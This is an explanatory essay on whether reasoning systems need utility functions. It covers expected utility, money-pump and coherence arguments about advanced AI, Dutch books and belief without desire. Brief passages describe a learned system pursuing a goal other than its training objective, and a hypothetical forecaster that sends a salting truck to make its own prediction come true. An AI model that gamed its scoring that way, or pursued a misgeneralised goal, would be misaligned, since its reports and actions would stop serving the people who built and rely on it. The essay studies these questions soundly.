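# Does a reasoning system need a utility function? Language, inference and goals in minds and machines

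## What are utility functions, goals and inference, and what is in dispute?

A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes an agent prefers more. Decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, uses utility functions to describe what people want, and artificial intelligence researchers adopted them to describe what a machine is for. Someone who works out that a number is prime moves from some statements to others, and it isn't obvious that this reasoning involves wanting anything. Some theorists hold that anything that reasons must have preferences and plan toward goals. Others hold that representation and inference alone can explain thinking, including thinking in words. This old disagreement now has a practical side because language models, the programs behind chat assistants, produce what reads as reasoning, and their makers start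 by training them to predict text.

### Preference and expected utility

A preference is a comparison between options. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the term, a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam considers Cardiff more desirable or choice-worthy. If she can compare any two options on a finite list, and her comparisons never run in a circle, numbers can represent her ranking. These numbers show only the order, so 1, 2 and 3 represent a ranking of three options as well as 1, 2 and 300 do.

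To get at how much she prefers one thing to another, decision theorists use lotteries. Say that she ranks Bangkok between the other two cities. Offer her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery with some chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, and adjust the chance until she doesn't mind which she gets. Suppose that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. Put Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. The *expected utility* of the lottery is the sum, over its outcomes, of probability times utility:

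$$EU = \sum_i p_i\,u(o_i) = \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{3}{4}\cdot 1 = \tfrac{3}{4}$$

So Bangkok, which she likes as much as the lottery, also has a utility of 3/4. The scale is arbitrary. If Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok comes out at 4 and all her choices stay the same, so a utility of 4 has no meaning by itself.

Expected utility theory holds that a decision-maker ought to pick the option with the highest such sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls it the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. According to a well-known theorem, anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses *as if* she were calculating these sums and picking the highest, whether or not she has ever done so.

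There is less agreement about what a preference is. On the "revealed preference" view, popular among economists, preferences are nothing more than choice behaviour. Most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a kind of judgment that explains the behaviour. If preferring is just choosing, then even a machine that sorts coins into trays has preferences about coins, and the claim that every reasoner has preferences is trivially true. Anyone who makes that claim on the judgment view has to show that every reasoner makes such judgments.

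### The icy bridge

Suppose a system reads "the bridge is icy" and "icy bridges are closed", and concludes "the bridge is closed". It has *representations*, internal states that stand for something and can be wrong about it. It makes an *inference* when it moves from some representations to others that they support, by logic or by probability. If it is unsure about the ice, it can hold a *credence*, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. If its credence that the bridge is icy is 0.9 and it is certain of the rule, its credence that the bridge is closed should be at least 0.9.

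A second system reads the same sentences and reaches the same conclusion, but because it wants to cross the river. Wanting here means that it stores a description of an outcome, being on the far bank, and a utility for each way things could go: 1 for crossing by the near bridge, 0.8 for crossing by a bridge upstream (a longer walk), and 0 for ending up at a barrier. It predicts where each action would lead. Its credence that the near bridge is closed is 0.9, so heading there has an expected utility of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. If the upstream bridge is certainly open, heading there has an expected utility of 0.8, so the system goes upstream. This is *goal-directed planning*, choosing actions because they are predicted to bring about a represented outcome.

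Both systems make the same inference, and it is equally sound in each. If an engineer rewrites the second system's ranking so that staying home scores highest, its action changes but its credence about the bridge stays the same. The systems differ in why they made the inference. The first applied a rule to two sentences it received. The second could have inferred endless other things from what it knew, but it reasoned about the state of the bridge because that mattered to its aim of crossing.

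### Three senses of having a utility function

Saying that a system "has a utility function" can mean any of three things. It can mean that the system has an *as-if utility function*, which an observer may be able to fit to its behaviour whether or not anything inside the system corresponds to it. It can mean that the system has an *explicit utility function*, which it stores and uses to choose. Or it can mean that the system had a *training objective*, a score engineers used to adjust it while it learned. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes nearly the same distinctions but calls the three behavioral objective, mesa-objective and base objective, respectively.

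A thermostat set to 20 degrees has only a utility function, in the sense that it behaves as though it were maximising a number that is higher for temperatures nearer 20. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as it cools and closes a switch. The device doesn't compare outcomes or predict anything, and nobody trained it. Calling the number on the dial its goal is harmless for everyday purposes, but the mathematician Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a test that shows how little the dial does. The thermostat's output is wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room cools, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, which cools the room further. A system that ranked temperatures and had a model of what its switch now did would stop.

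A traditional chess program has an explicit utility function but no training objective. Its programmers write a rule that scores positions, with points for features such as having a queen or a safe king. The program looks several moves ahead, scores the positions it could reach and plays toward the best one. Most people watching would say that it plays to win, which is a decent as-if description but doesn't quite match the rule the program stores. If the rule overvalues queens, the program will keep its queen even when sacrificing it would lead to a checkmate too many moves ahead for the program to find, and an observer who expected the winning move will be wrong.

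A different chess program might be a neural network with the training objective of matching the moves strong humans made in millions of recorded games. It may play well enough that we can predict most of what it does by assuming it is trying to win. Yet it need not score positions or look ahead. It might have learned to do something similar because that helps it match human moves, but we could only find out by examining the network's internal workings.

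As-if utility functions are very easy to construct. Hubinger and colleagues point out that one can be written even for a bottle cap, assigning 1 if the cap does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. The cap maximises this function perfectly, but knowing that is useless. The cap does keep water in the bottle, but the designer, not the cap, searched through possible caps for one that would. An as-if utility function is useful when it predicts behaviour in new situations more briefly than a list of everything the system does.

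Levine notes that the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a model of the world with a goal. A walker who heads for the upstream bridge may want to cross quickly and believe that the near bridge is shut, or she may believe that it is open and like the view upstream. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) also observes that definitions which compare a system with one that is optimal for a given goal go wrong when the system cannot achieve that goal. A weak chess program might lose every game, and its record would not look like the pursuit of any goal, even though it has an explicit scoring rule.

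The step people most often take without noticing is from training objective to explicit utility function. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a program that earns reward for reaching doors in a maze, where every door during training happens to be red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, the program might go to the doors, or it might use the same skill at mazes to reach the red objects. Its training score could not have shown which it would do. They also give the example of natural selection, which favours organisms that pass on their genes but produced human beings, who plan in pursuit of many things and sometimes decide to have no children.

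*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls log-probability a language model's "implicit utility function", because training pushes the network to maximise the log-probability of its training text. This is a legitimate modelling choice and lets the paper use tools from game theory, but it doesn't show that the network prefers likely text, or prefers anything. The paper uses "utility function" for the training objective, whereas the term ordinarily has one of the other two senses.

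### Representing a goal and having one

A third system in the river example reads that Anna wants to get across, that the near bridge is closed and that there is another one upstream, and it concludes that Anna will walk upstream. This system represents a goal, possibly in great detail, as a novelist or a detective would. But the goal is Anna's, and it is one of the system's premises, just as the ice is.

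The two cases differ in how the system uses the representation. Changing "Anna wants to cross" to "Anna wants to stay home" changes what the third system forecasts, while changing the corresponding entry in the second system changes where it goes. So finding a goal represented inside a system doesn't show that the system has that goal. We also need to know whether the system uses the representation to select its own actions.

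The test is harder to apply to a program whose only actions are words. If the third system's job is to write Anna's diary, its forecast of what she would write next is its output, so her goal now shapes what it does. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) studies models that write computer code, where a task such as sorting a list breaks down into sub-goals like merging two halves. It finds components whose output encodes the upcoming sub-goal, and this encoding can trigger the same sub-goal in a different programming language, where the words of the code differ. This is better evidence than a description of a goal would be, because the encoding affects what the model writes. But it doesn't show that the model has a utility function, since an encoding of "merge the halves next" can steer the next lines of a program without any ranking of outcomes.

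### Language models, in plain words

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. It takes in text and returns a probability for every *token*, a word or piece of a word, that might come next. Engineers train it on existing text. At each point, the model receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the text is "the bridge is icy and icy bridges are closed, so the bridge is", and the next word is "closed". The penalty is about 0.11 if the model gave "closed" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gave it 0.1. An automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters to lower the average penalty across an enormous body of writing. In Levine's terms, this brings the model's distribution over texts closer to that of human writing.

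The result is a *base model*, which can generate text as well as score it. To generate text, a program draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

A base model is about as close as present technology comes to a *predictor*, a system whose outputs are estimates of what is true or what comes next, rather than choices made for their effects. During this training, a guess has almost no effects, because the text already exists and the next line will be the same whatever the model guessed. However, the penalty determines only what the network should output, not how the network computes it. An internal process resembling planning might help it predict the next move in a chess game or the next step in a proof.

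Developers make chat assistants by training base models further, first to follow instructions and satisfy human preferences. Levine also lists newer stages, including *reinforcement learning* on mathematics and coding tasks whose results a program can verify. In this stage, the model writes whole answers, a checker gives each one a reward, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. Many of these models write out intermediate steps before answering (*written reasoning*, or chain of thought). Training can strengthen a step because the final answer was right, even if the step would look odd in human prose.

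This is a much more plausible way to produce goal pursuit than predicting fixed text. But the reward is still a training objective, a number that the training procedure uses to alter the model from outside. Levine warns that a system trained on a reward often does not adopt it as its effective utility function, especially when the conditions of use differ from those of training.

### Reasoning as action, or reasoning first and values later

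The first position began with one of the earliest artificial intelligence programs, the Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon completed in 1956 to find proofs in elementary symbolic logic. Their paper about it, *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958), already contains the basic argument. Rules of inference, they wrote, are "permissive, not mandatory". The rules tell you which steps are legal, as the rules of chess do, but there are far too many legal steps to try them all, so something must pick out the ones that lead to the theorem you want to prove.

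The Logic Theorist's goal was the theorem it had to prove, and it worked backward from there. To prove B, it looked for a known result of the form "A implies B" and then tried to prove A. When asked to prove "p implies p", it first searched for a theorem that it could turn into this one by substitution, and found none. Another method of working backward led to the subproblem "prove p", which is hopeless because p could be any statement. Then it found "p implies (p or p)" among its known theorems. That left "(p or p) implies p" to prove, which was an axiom. Given the first 52 theorems of the second chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica* in order, the program proved 38, about half of them in under a minute each. A year after finishing it, Newell, Shaw and Simon built the General Problem Solver, which made the dependence on goals explicit. Its method, means–ends analysis,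 compares the present situation with the desired one and looks for an operation that will reduce the difference.

In its strongest form, the position that grew from this work holds that reasoning is something a system does one step at a time, with limited time and memory. At every point the system could take many valid steps, nearly all of them pointless, or it could stop. Taking one step rather than another is an action, and a system that does this well must have some standard for which step is better. Logic can't supply that standard, because it doesn't rank valid steps. Even concluding that "the bridge is closed" involves a decision when the credence is only 0.9, since whether 0.9 is enough to stop inquiring depends on how bad a mistake would be. A system with no values would have no reason to start thinking about the bridge or to stop.

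Those who hold the second position can grant that reasoning takes one path among many, but they deny that this makes it a choice, since water running downhill does the same. Whether two sentences about ice support a third depends on what the sentences mean, not on what anyone wants. A mechanism can be built or trained to follow such relations of support, and to follow the useful ones first, without ever representing one outcome as better than another. The formula for expected utility likewise takes probabilities and utilities as separate inputs, so you can replace all the utilities without changing any probability. On this view, values enter when someone uses the conclusion, by cancelling the trip or walking upstream. As for when to stop reasoning, a system can report a probability of 0.9 and leave the decision to whoever has to cross.

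Both sides can accept every fact about the Logic Theorist. It stored and consulted a goal, but that goal was a formula that the experimenters supplied and that a derivation either reached or didn't. The program did not rank states of the world, or even proofs, so a long proof served as well as a short one. If such a target counts as a value, the first position is correct, but it claims only that a reasoner needs a question and some way of telling which steps bear on it. The Logic Theorist does not support the stronger claim that worries people about advanced AI, which is that a sufficiently good reasoner must also have preferences about what happens outside its reasoning.

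## Do the theorems of rational choice give every reasoner a utility function?

The best-known argument for that stronger claim starts from a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns someone who has preferences among lotteries. If her preferences satisfy four axioms, then some utility function fits them, which means that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The reverse also holds, so anyone whose preferences fit such a function satisfies all four axioms:

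- *Completeness*. Given any two lotteries, she prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*. If she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then she likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*. If she prefers X to Y, she also prefers some chance of X (and otherwise Z) to the same chance of Y (and otherwise Z).
- *Continuity*. If she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y in her eyes, and some other gamble between them is worse.

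Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes someone whose preferences violate the continuity axiom. She prefers two candy bars to one, and either to sudden death, but she would not accept any risk of death, however small, to get the second bar. No utility function fits her preferences, because any finite difference in utility between death and one candy bar would make some tiny risk worth taking.

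Independence makes a 0.1 increase in probability count the same whether it goes from 0 to 0.1 or from 0.9 to 1. The forum post *On The Independence Axiom* says that most of the theorem's power comes from this axiom. Someone who breaks only this axiom can still rank every lottery consistently, but her ranking need not follow expected utility. The post counts completeness among the relatively uncontroversial axioms, but critics have since found that completeness is the weakest part of the argument about AI.

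The theorem takes for granted that there are preferences, and nothing in it explains why they should satisfy the axioms.

### Paying for what you already have

In 2007 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system whose preferences fit no utility function has vulnerabilities that make it lose resources for nothing in return. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of advanced AI, has defended the same idea at length. People call this a *coherence argument*. A strategy is *dominated* if another available strategy is better in at least one way the agent cares about and worse in none. According to the argument, an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes follow dominated strategies. A sufficiently advanced system wouldn't do that, so it will maximise expected utility.

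The usual illustration is a *money pump*. Suppose a traveller prefers Amsterdam to Bangkok, Bangkok to Cardiff, and Cardiff to Amsterdam, and will pay a penny to swap a ticket for one she prefers. She has 100 pence and a ticket to Amsterdam. She pays a dealer a penny to swap it for a ticket to Cardiff, another to swap Cardiff for Bangkok, and a third to swap Bangkok for Amsterdam. She now has her original ticket and 97 pence, and after 33 such rounds she has one penny left.

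She could protect herself by thinking ahead. If she knows that the dealer will make exactly three offers, she can see that accepting the second would lead her to accept the third and end up back at Amsterdam with less money, so she stops at Cardiff. Gustafsson answers with a different set of offers. The dealer first asks for a penny to go away. If she refuses, he will offer Bangkok for her Amsterdam ticket at no charge, and if she refuses that, he will offer Cardiff. She reasons backward. At the last offer she would take Cardiff, since she prefers it to Amsterdam. The offer before it is therefore a choice between Bangkok and Cardiff, and she would take Bangkok. That makes her first choice one between Bangkok and Amsterdam less a penny, and she prefers Amsterdam even at that price. So she pays the penny, although she could have kept her ticket for free by refusing all three offers.

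This is a good argument against preferences that run in a circle, but it falls far short of showing that every reasoner has a utility function. The dealer also can't take money from a system that only works out whether a bridge is closed, because the system has nothing it would pay to change.

### A robot that only twitches

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, grants that a system much smarter than us would look to us like a maximiser of expected utility. The AI safety researcher denies that this tells us how it will behave. Let a *policy* be a rule that fixes which action a system takes after every possible history, where a history is everything it has observed and done so far. For any policy whatever, define

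$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A system that follows the policy scores 1 at every step, and any other behaviour would score less, so every system perfectly maximises some utility function. Shah's examples are a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a table of random actions. It's hard to see what exploiting the twitching robot would mean, since it isn't trying to keep anything. The function is as easy to write, and as useless, as the one Hubinger and colleagues wrote for a bottle cap.

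How does this get past the four axioms? Two of them, independence and continuity, are about lotteries, and in Shah's setting we only ever see the system end up with one history instead of another. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes the same point more generally. If the outcomes are whole histories and there are countably many of them, then any complete and transitive ranking already has a utility function. One way to build it is to list the histories as $h_1, h_2, h_3$ and so on, and to set

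$$u(h)=\sum_{n\,:\,h_n \text{ ranks below } h} \frac{1}{2^{n}}$$

A history that ranks higher has more histories below it, so it gets a larger number. If we then *define* the system's preferences among lotteries by the expected value of $u$, independence and continuity hold automatically.

A commenter on the forum post *Are there other better theories of rational agents?* asks what observation could count against the von Neumann–Morgenstern framework itself, rather than show only that a particular agent breaks an axiom. If outcomes are whole histories, no behaviour could show even that an agent breaks an axiom.

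Shah adds that his useless agents could in principle be intelligent. The twitching robot might contain a part that predicts the future very accurately but isn't connected to the motors. He agrees that nobody would build this, but says that this follows from a fact about builders, not from intelligence alone. He also makes an exception for explicit utility functions. A function that a system stores has to be fairly simple, and he expects maximising a simple function to usually look like pursuing a goal. So even if the coherence argument works, it establishes only an as-if utility function, while the worrying behaviour comes from something closer to an explicit one. In an August 2026 forum discussion of *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, one participant similarly held that these arguments restrict how an observer can model behaviour but don't specify how the agent makes decisions.

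### What counts as an outcome

The obvious reply to Shah is to forbid such fine-grained outcomes. If an outcome is only the ticket and the money that the traveller ends up with, the theorem has content again, because no utility function fits her. Such a function would have to rank Amsterdam above Bangkok, Bangkok above Cardiff, and Cardiff above Amsterdam.

Economists have a neat version of this for shopping. Suppose someone buys two loaves on a day when bread costs £2 and one loaf on a day when it costs £1. She spends £5 on three loaves, and by switching the two days' purchases she could have had the same three loaves for £4. That pound is a money pump. A utility function for bread, with money subtracted, would have to make the second loaf worth at least £2 to her (she bought it at that price) and at most £1 (she declined it at that price). *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024)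 states the general result: a record of purchases contains no money pump if and only if some well-behaved function $U$ exists such that each purchase $\mathbf{x}^t$, at prices $\mathbf{p}^t$, maximises

$$U(\mathbf{x})-\mathbf{p}^t\cdot\mathbf{x}$$

This argument does go from "nobody could have made money out of her" to "a utility function fits her choices", but it works because only bread and money count. If she had guests on the expensive day, there was nothing wrong with her shopping.

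So someone has to decide which differences between outcomes count. Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires you to be indifferent between them. That is a substantive claim about what it is reasonable to care about, and no theorem provides it. Shah agrees that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is more interesting when outcomes are snapshots of the world, but he sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utilities attach to snapshots rather than to its own actions. For example, a trading program could assign utility 1 to making whatever legal trade the most profitable trader would make, and 0 to anything else. It would be coherent and make a good deal of money, but it would have no reason to break the law to make more.

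### Pressure from the inside

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts the construction but disputes what Shah concludes from it. Although Shah shows that coherence rules out no behaviour, Grace points out that it could still make some behaviour much more likely, and that whether a system is coherent depends on what it actually prefers and believes as well as on what it does.

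Her example is an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one at $7 that adds morning classes, then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner ends up paying $6 a week and can't attend the classes that the upgrade was for. If the program has internal preferences for saving money and for better memberships, but weighs them differently in each comparison, it is wasting something it prefers to have, even though an observer could say that it likes exactly this sequence of purchases. The program and its makers then have a reason to fix the weights, and a competitor without the fault has an advantage.

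Grace expects such repairs to leave a system close to where it started. If it values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones, it will more likely settle on twelve than develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. She also expects it to waste less, and so to push more steadily toward whatever it already favoured, which is why she describes a "force" toward goal-directedness.

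Grace's argument seems convincing within limits that she herself acknowledges. She doesn't know how strong the force toward coherence is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, yet they still violate expected utility in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between lotteries. She also says the arguments don't obviously apply to a creature that has nothing like preferences. The force can make existing preferences more coherent, but it doesn't explain how a system that only draws conclusions would acquire preferences unless its makers or competitors introduced them. The idea that long tasks require wanting is a separate argument.

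### Preferences with gaps

In 2023 the philosopher Thornley objected that the coherence argument relies on a theorem that doesn't exist, one showing that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk pursuing a dominated strategy. He found that none of the results people cite for it reaches that conclusion. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, and a similar one by the statistician Leonard Savage, connect axioms to utility functions but don't involve losses. Dutch book arguments do involve losses, but they restrict only credences. The complete class theorem links undominated policies to expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

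An agent that has to choose between two options can still have incomplete preferences, because lacking a preference isn't always the same as being indifferent. Suppose a woman can have a month in Lisbon or her grandmother's piano, and she prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a penny to either option would make her prefer that option. If the penny makes no difference, she has what philosophers call a *preferential gap*, and no utility function can represent her preferences. The function would have to give Lisbon and the piano the same number, since she prefers neither. It would have to give Lisbon plus a penny that number too, since she doesn't prefer either that or the piano. But she prefers Lisbon plus a penny to Lisbon alone, so their numbers would have to differ.

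She still has plenty of values. We could give her two utility functions, one for pleasure and one for family, and say that she prefers an option only when neither function ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly uses several utilities to model the people AI systems assist, and doesn't assume completeness. The paper also objects to the data developers use to align AI systems with human preferences, because people generally have to pick one of two answers and can't say that the two are incomparable. If so, a model of human preferences may be complete because of how the data was collected.

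A dealer might try to exploit her by offering two swaps. She starts with the month in Lisbon (A) and can keep it or swap it for the piano (B). If she swaps, she can then keep B or swap it for the same month in Lisbon less a penny (A-minus). Neither swap goes against her preferences, but if she makes both, she has followed a dominated strategy, because she ends up with A-minus when she could have had A.

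She doesn't have to make both swaps, though. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option you like less than one you have already turned down. Under this policy, she won't take A-minus after turning down A, so she keeps the piano. She loses nothing by doing so, because she doesn't prefer A-minus to the piano.

The policy never makes her act against a preference if her strict preferences are transitive and, as Thornley assumes, she knows the offers in advance and can reason backward. To do so, it would have to forbid some option X, because she likes X less than an A that she turned down, when the only other option, Y, is one she likes even less than X. By transitivity, she would like Y less than A as well. Both remaining options would then be worse than A, and she would have foreseen this and kept A. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that Petersen (2023) has developed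 the idea into a formal choice rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

An observer would find her slightly odd. She always refuses A-minus after turning down A, but she might take A-minus if it and B were the only things she had ever been offered. No utility function over final holdings captures this pattern. A utility function over whole histories does, but functions of that kind can capture any pattern of choices.

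### Gustafsson's defence

Gustafsson agrees that the short tree doesn't compel anyone. He thinks a careful person would refuse the first swap, because it could lead to something worse than A and can't lead to anything she likes better. So he builds a longer set of offers that also catches careful people. The woman again starts with A.

1. The dealer asks for a penny to go away.
2. If she refuses, he asks for two pence to go away.
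3. If she refuses, he offers the piano for her month in Lisbon, with no charge.
4. If she refuses, he offers the same swap for a penny.

At the fourth offer she has a gap between Lisbon and the piano less a penny, so she might choose either. Refusing the third offer might therefore leave her with the piano less a penny, when she could have the piano for nothing. Refusing can't get her anything she prefers to the piano, so a careful person takes the piano. That makes the second offer a choice between the piano and Lisbon less two pence, and again she might choose either. Refusing the first offer might therefore leave her with Lisbon less two pence, when she could have Lisbon less one. So she pays the penny, although she could have kept Lisbon for free by refusing every offer.

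Thornley's policy protects her here as well. At the fourth offer she has already turned down the free piano, so she won't pay a penny for it. She can therefore refuse the dealer's first two demands and end up with Lisbon or the piano without paying anything. Gustafsson replies that what is rational at each point depends only on what you can still reach from there, a principle he calls *decision-tree separability*. The free piano is gone by the fourth offer, so refusing because of it is like finishing a bad meal because you have paid for it. He concedes that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required people to follow any plan they don't prefer to abandon. But he can't see why rationality would require this, since the reason for making the plan may no longer apply.

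Even if Gustafsson is right about that, it doesn't save the argument about AI, because he is asking what rationality requires, while Omohundro and Yudkowsky were predicting what advanced systems will be like. It's easy to build a machine that remembers which offers it has declined, and such a machine avoids losing money whether or not its choices are rational. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser and that rationality doesn't require anyone to be resolute. Completeness also matters more than the other axioms here, because Gustafsson relies on it in his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also cites Bales (2023), who argues that behaving like an expected utility maximiser can have significant drawbacks and limited benefits in practice.

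Shah replied to Thornley that theorems always have assumptions, and offered a small theorem of his own. Suppose an agent can say, for any two possible worlds, how much it would pay to move from one to the other. Suppose also that it never loses money on a series of moves that ends where it began. If it would pay to go from the first world to the second and from the second to the third, then someone would have to pay it to go back to the first. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only cyclic preferences. Shah had already said that it assumes completeness, since the agent names a price for every pair. They ended up agreeing about the mathematics and disagreeing mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake. Shah thinks the case for AI risk can't rest on coherence theorems alone. It also needs an argument that AI will be goal-directed, and he thinks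 there are plausible arguments for that.

### Obeying the axioms and missing an improvement

Li (2026), in *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, attacks the link from the other side. Savage's theorem is more ambitious than von Neumann and Morgenstern's, because it derives a person's probabilities as well as her utilities from her preferences. It allows any set of possible states to count as an event, and it needs infinitely many states. Li, working with Jingni Yang, proved that when the states are countably infinite, nobody can satisfy all of Savage's axioms and also always prefer an option that is better throughout some event she takes seriously. (For larger infinities the proof needs an extra assumption from set theory.)

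Savage's probabilities need only be *finitely* additive, so an event with a probability of 1/2 can consist of infinitely many pieces, $E_1, E_2, E_3, \ldots$, each with a probability of zero. Suppose that one prize is £10 and another is £10 plus £$1/n$ if piece $E_n$ occurs. The second prize is better in every state belonging to the event. But the first thousand pieces have a combined probability of zero, so we can ignore them, and in the rest the bonus is less than a tenth of a penny. We can ignore any finite number of pieces in the same way, leaving only bonuses as small as we like. As long as utility doesn't jump just above £10, the difference in expected utility is therefore smaller than any positive number, so it is zero and Savage's agent is indifferent between the prizes.

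Li says this is not a money pump and calls the implications for AI speculative, though in a separate forum comment Li claims that a simple Dutch book is available. The abstract of *Savage Without Monotonicity* lists several ways to block the construction, including assuming countable additivity, as most working mathematicians do, or adding dominance as an axiom. The construction does not affect a computer with finite memory. But the coherence argument nearly equates satisfying the axioms with avoiding dominated choices. Thornley describes an agent that avoids dominated choices without maximising expected utility, and Li's agent maximises expected utility but does not always prefer the better option.

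### A system that only believes

Everything so far has been about agents that prefer some things to others. There are also theorems about the credences of a system like the one that reads two sentences about ice and concludes that a bridge is closed.

The physicist Richard Cox showed in 1946 that if degrees of belief are numbers and satisfy certain consistency conditions, they can be rescaled to follow the rules of probability. The conditions don't involve money, choices or wanting. One is that your confidence that a bridge is icy and closed should depend only on your confidence that it's icy and your confidence that it's closed if it's icy.

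Dutch books do involve money. Suppose a system has a credence of 0.6 that the bridge is icy and also 0.6 that it isn't. A bookmaker sells it two tickets at 60p each, one paying £1 if there is ice and the other paying £1 if there isn't. The system spends £1.20 and gets back £1 whatever happens. *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (2024) repeats the known result that the same can happen over time to anyone who doesn't update by the rules of probability. Suppose the system's credence in frost tonight is 0.5. Its credence in ice *given* frost is 0.9, but after seeing frost it would move to only 0.7. The bookmaker sells it a £1 ticket on ice for 90p, refundable if there is no frost, and a second ticket for 10p that pays 20p if there is frost. If frost comes, he buys back the ice ticket for 70p, so the system loses 20p on that ticket and gains 10p on the other, a net loss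 of 10p. If no frost comes, the system gets its 90p back but still loses the 10p it paid for the second ticket.

A system that only has beliefs would never buy the tickets. The bets expose an inconsistency in its credences that exists whether or not anyone bets. Even a system that does bet could correct its credences and keep whatever preferences it had.

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce made the point without bets, by measuring how far credences are from the truth. One common measure, the Brier penalty, is the square of the difference between your credence and 1 if the claim is true, or 0 if it's false. The system with credence 0.6 that there is ice and 0.6 that there isn't gets a total penalty of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whether or not there is ice. With 0.5 for each, its penalty would be 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. Its credences are therefore further from the truth than they need to be either way,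 and Joyce proved that something similar is true of any credences that break the laws of probability.

The Brier penalty also rewards honesty. If your credence in ice is 0.7 and you report $r$, you expect to pay

$$0.7(1-r)^2+0.3\,r^2 = 0.21+(r-0.7)^2$$

Reporting 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.21, while reporting 1 to sound certain gives 0.30. The logarithmic penalty that engineers use to train language models is also lowest in expectation when the model gives each next token its true probability.

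Formally, the score can be treated as a utility function, because it attaches a number to each combination of a report and a state of the bridge, and the honest report has the best expected score. Someone who holds that every reasoner has values could say that a good believer values accuracy, but we can judge a system by a standard it doesn't pursue. A thermometer can be two degrees out without having accuracy as a goal, and a credence can be too high in the same way.

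Suppose the system has a button that sends out a truck to salt the bridge. Its credence in ice is 0.7, so its expected Brier penalty is 0.21. If salting were certain to melt the ice, the system could send the truck, report 0 and incur no penalty. A system that used the Brier score as an explicit utility function for choosing actions as well as reports would therefore press the button. Joyce's argument gives it no reason to do so, because the argument compares different credences while holding the condition of the bridge fixed. An engineer could use the score as a training objective and get a system that reports 0.7 and doesn't press the button.

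## Can something believe, and mean what it says, without wanting anything?

A system that reports a 0.7 probability of ice but doesn't send out the salting truck seems to believe something without wanting anything. Many philosophers would object to calling its state a belief. They think a state counts as a belief partly because it combines with desires to produce action, so a system with no desires has no beliefs either, however well its internal states track the ice.

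### The Weather Watchers

The best-known case on the other side comes from Galen Strawson's *Mental Reality* (1994). He imagines the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures who are rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the local weather. They have sensations, emotions, beliefs and desires, and they understand that they live in a world of objects in space. But they can't behave in any way and aren't even disposed to. They can't decide to picture a snow shower, because their thoughts just come to them. Strawson holds that they can want it to be sunny even though they know they have no power over the weather.

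Strawson argues against the theory of desire that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes as the most widely held. In the better version of this theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions you believe are likely to bring it about. If a Watcher can hope for sun with no disposition to act, the theory is false. Strawson ties desire to pleasure instead, so a Watcher wants sun because sun would please her.

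Strawson's story, then, contains plenty of wanting. It separates the mind from behaviour, whereas the question here is whether belief can exist without desire. In *Wanting and Affect*, the philosopher Neil Roughley extends the story. He thinks that to want something is to have an attitude you could express by saying "Let it be the case that …", and that pleasure is only a typical symptom of wanting. So he imagines Disaffected Weather Watchers, who feel neither pleasure nor displeasure but still set standards for the weather and note whether it meets them, even though this seems pointless to us. Roughley says we couldn't also take away their beliefs, because a creature can't want something to be the case without a conception of things being the case. But he adds that belief arguably doesn't depend on wanting in the same way.

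We can take away the standards as well. A plain forecaster, rooted like the others, expects rain by evening, then sees the clouds break up and expects it less. She has no view about which weather would be better.

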